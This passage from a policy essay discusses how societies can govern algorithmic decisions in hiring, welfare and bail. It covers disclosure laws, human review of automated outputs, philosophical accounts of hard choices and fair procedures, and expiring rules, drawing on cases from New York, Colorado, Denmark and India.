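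Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit and publish how the tool's results differ by sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company without an audit is breaking the law or exempt from it.

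Publishing comparisons can change behaviour where people agree on what counts as better. A Danish law of 2006 made larger firms report men's and women's pay to their employees but did not set that pay. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues compared firms just above and below the size limit and found that the law narrowed the pay gap by about two percentage points, mostly because men's pay rose more slowly. Nearly everyone in Denmark agreed that a narrower gap was an improvement. But when a university publishes its admission rates by race, some readers see progress and others see evidence for a lawsuit, so disclosure may sharpen the dispute.

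### Leaving the hard cases to people

The philosopher Ruth Chang has given a reason for leaving some decisions to people that would hold even if machines made no mistakes. Suppose one applicant for an apprenticeship scored 78 on the exam and has repaired engines since she was twelve, while another scored 84 and has no experience. Neither seems better overall. They are not exactly equal either. If they were, raising the first applicant's score to 79 would make her the better choice, and it doesn't seem to. Chang calls such options "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers think these cases show only that "better" is vague, or that the two options cannot be compared.

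In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang argues that AI designers have wrongly assumed that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another. A program that gives each applicant a single number will always rank one of any two applicants above the other or declare a tie. Chang wants machines that can recognise a hard choice and pass it to a person, who can then commit to one option. In her view, this commitment can itself create a reason for that option.

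Affirmative action shows a limit of the proposal. Someone who believes in hiring by exam alone sees no hard choice, since 84 is more than 78. Someone who wants to improve the position of a disadvantaged group may find it just as easy to choose the first applicant if she belongs to group B. A machine can flag the case as hard only if its designers have already decided which considerations count, but the two sides disagree about exactly that. Chang's theory is better at describing one person torn between options than two people who disagree and are each sure.

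A city could adapt the idea by running both versions and having a person review only the applicants who would be hired under one but not the other. In the earlier example, the exam alone led to 160 hires from group A and 40 from group B, while extra points for poor districts led to 132 and 68. At most 172 people are hired under both methods, so at least 28 of the 200 places are in dispute, with at least 56 applicants competing for them. This makes the disagreement smaller and easier to see, but whoever fills the disputed places still needs a version of equality.

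The evidence on how well people perform this task is mixed. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other ten percent did better, and their decisions were also fairer. Alex Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to depart from a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score. An applicant's result can therefore depend heavily on which reviewer she gets.

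Review can also be a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. Colorado's definition of meaningful review is meant to prevent such cases. The reviewer must have training and the power to override the system, must look at the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". But the new law treats insurers as compliant if they follow a separate Colorado statute on algorithms, so it would do little about a case like Cigna's.

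The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave staff wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. These workers had other information about each family and were used to relying on it. A regulator could run a similar test by planting a few false scores and counting how many the reviewers catch. This count would be more informative than the agreement rate, because a reviewer who agrees with the software 99 percent of the time may be careless or may have good software.

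The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also thought that such policies help officials justify adopting bad systems. He would require agencies to show in advance that a system suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. California's new rules, which also take effect on 1 January, create a similar risk. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only systems that make decisions without human involvement. A company can avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, but the reviewer must understand the output, analyse it and have the authority to change the result. In Colorado, adding a reviewer does not by itself exempt a system from the law.

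### Fair ways to choose a version

If someone has to choose, a fair procedure may give the losers a reason to accept the result. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, without first having to identify the true morality. He considered three ways to find them. Designers could look for principles that people already share, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where nobody knows their own place in society. Or they could combine people's views by voting or a similar method.

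The methods give different results when applied to reparations. Nearly everyone agrees that a government should compensate a person it has wronged, but people disagree about whether it should compensate her grandchildren after she dies. Behind a veil of ignorance, people who don't know whether they descend from slaves or from recent immigrants might mainly want protection against poverty, whatever its cause. That would support a welfare programme and no reparations. They might also want governments to know that they cannot escape a debt by waiting, which would support paying heirs. The answer depends on how much history people behind the veil are allowed to know, and somebody has to decide that beforehand. A vote would produce an answer, but as with any such vote, the result could depend on the wording of the question and the agenda. Gabriel's approach is more useful for explaining why a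 losing side should accept a decision than for reaching one.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve vagueness about what makes a system safe or fair. They say developers should discuss that question with the people affected at each stage, from defining the problem and choosing the inputs to putting the system into use, and keep channels open for complaints afterwards. They regard deliberation as a goal of AI safety in its own right.

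The Dutch childcare benefits model would have been a good candidate for open deliberation. If the office had shown its list of indicators to foreign parents, the Polish nurse could have pointed out that the law gave her the same claim as her neighbour. Instead, the office used nationality as an indicator for years before the regulator's findings made this public. But Dutch politicians and taxpayers who were angry about the Bulgarian fraud also had a stake in the system, and they far outnumbered the foreign parents, so an open discussion in 2013 might have approved the indicator. Deliberation would have exposed the choice to use nationality, but foreign parents would still have needed a legal right that the majority could not override.

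*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, questions whether an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences. Preferences may be uninformed or inconsistent, and there is no neutral way to combine those of different people. The paper proposes that each system follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. People already expect different things of a judge, a nurse and a salesman without agreeing on a general theory of ethics.

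This helps with part of the dispute over affirmative action. People could agree that software for university recruiters should search neglected districts for applicants, and that software for admissions officers should apply the same criteria to everyone. Many Americans seem to want roughly this combination, since they favour diversity and dislike the use of race in selection. On its natural reading, the exemption in Colorado's first law made the same distinction between recruiting and selection.

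Drawing this line did not end the dispute, however. xAI and the Justice Department still challenged the exemption, and federal guidance from 2025 warns against recruiting in places chosen mainly for their racial composition. People also disagree about the role of an admissions officer. Some think the job is to reward achievement, and others think it is to train leaders for the whole society. Negotiating standards role by role works best when the role predates the dispute and people agree on it more than they do on the disputed value.

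### Rules with an end date

A fixed term lets opponents accept a version they would resist if it were permanent. If a rule uses race, an end date also helps in court, because American judges ask whether such a rule has a logical end point. xAI complained that Colorado's exemption had no such end point.

A rule written to expire may instead be extended or made permanent. India's constitution of 1950 reserved seats in parliament and the state assemblies for Scheduled Castes, the groups once called untouchables, and for Scheduled Tribes. The reservation was to last ten years, but Parliament has extended it seven times, most recently until 2030. In the United States, sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

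Other temporary rules have lapsed on schedule. Congress let its ten-year ban on assault weapons expire in 2004, and India let the seats set aside for Anglo-Indians lapse in 2020 while renewing the other reserved seats. A renewal can also be a considered decision. Indian legislators could reasonably conclude that caste discrimination had not ended after ten years, or after seventy. Still, a renewal is weak evidence that a rule works if the people voting on it owe their seats to it or fear blame for ending it.

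A review also needs evidence. One subsection of Colorado's new law expires at the start of 2030. Until then, the attorney general must generally give companies sixty days to correct a violation before he takes them to court, if he thinks it can be corrected. The subsection also requires him to report to the legislature each January from 2028, so lawmakers will receive two reports. The reports will give the number of lawsuits and grace periods, but they need not include how many people a system wrongly rejected or whether those people came disproportionately from one group.

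The provision for a deadlock matters as much as the length of the term. Suppose the nine council members adopt ranking by risk of eviction for three years. When the term ends, four want to keep it, three want to rank by how much a grant would help, and two want to abolish the grants. No option has the five votes it needs. If the programme ends automatically, the grants are abolished although seven members want to help tenants. If the old rule continues, the four who support it have no reason to bargain. The council could provide that, without a new majority, the office will choose among eligible households by lottery. Some grants would then go to families in little danger of eviction, but both of the larger groups would have a reason to reach a deal.
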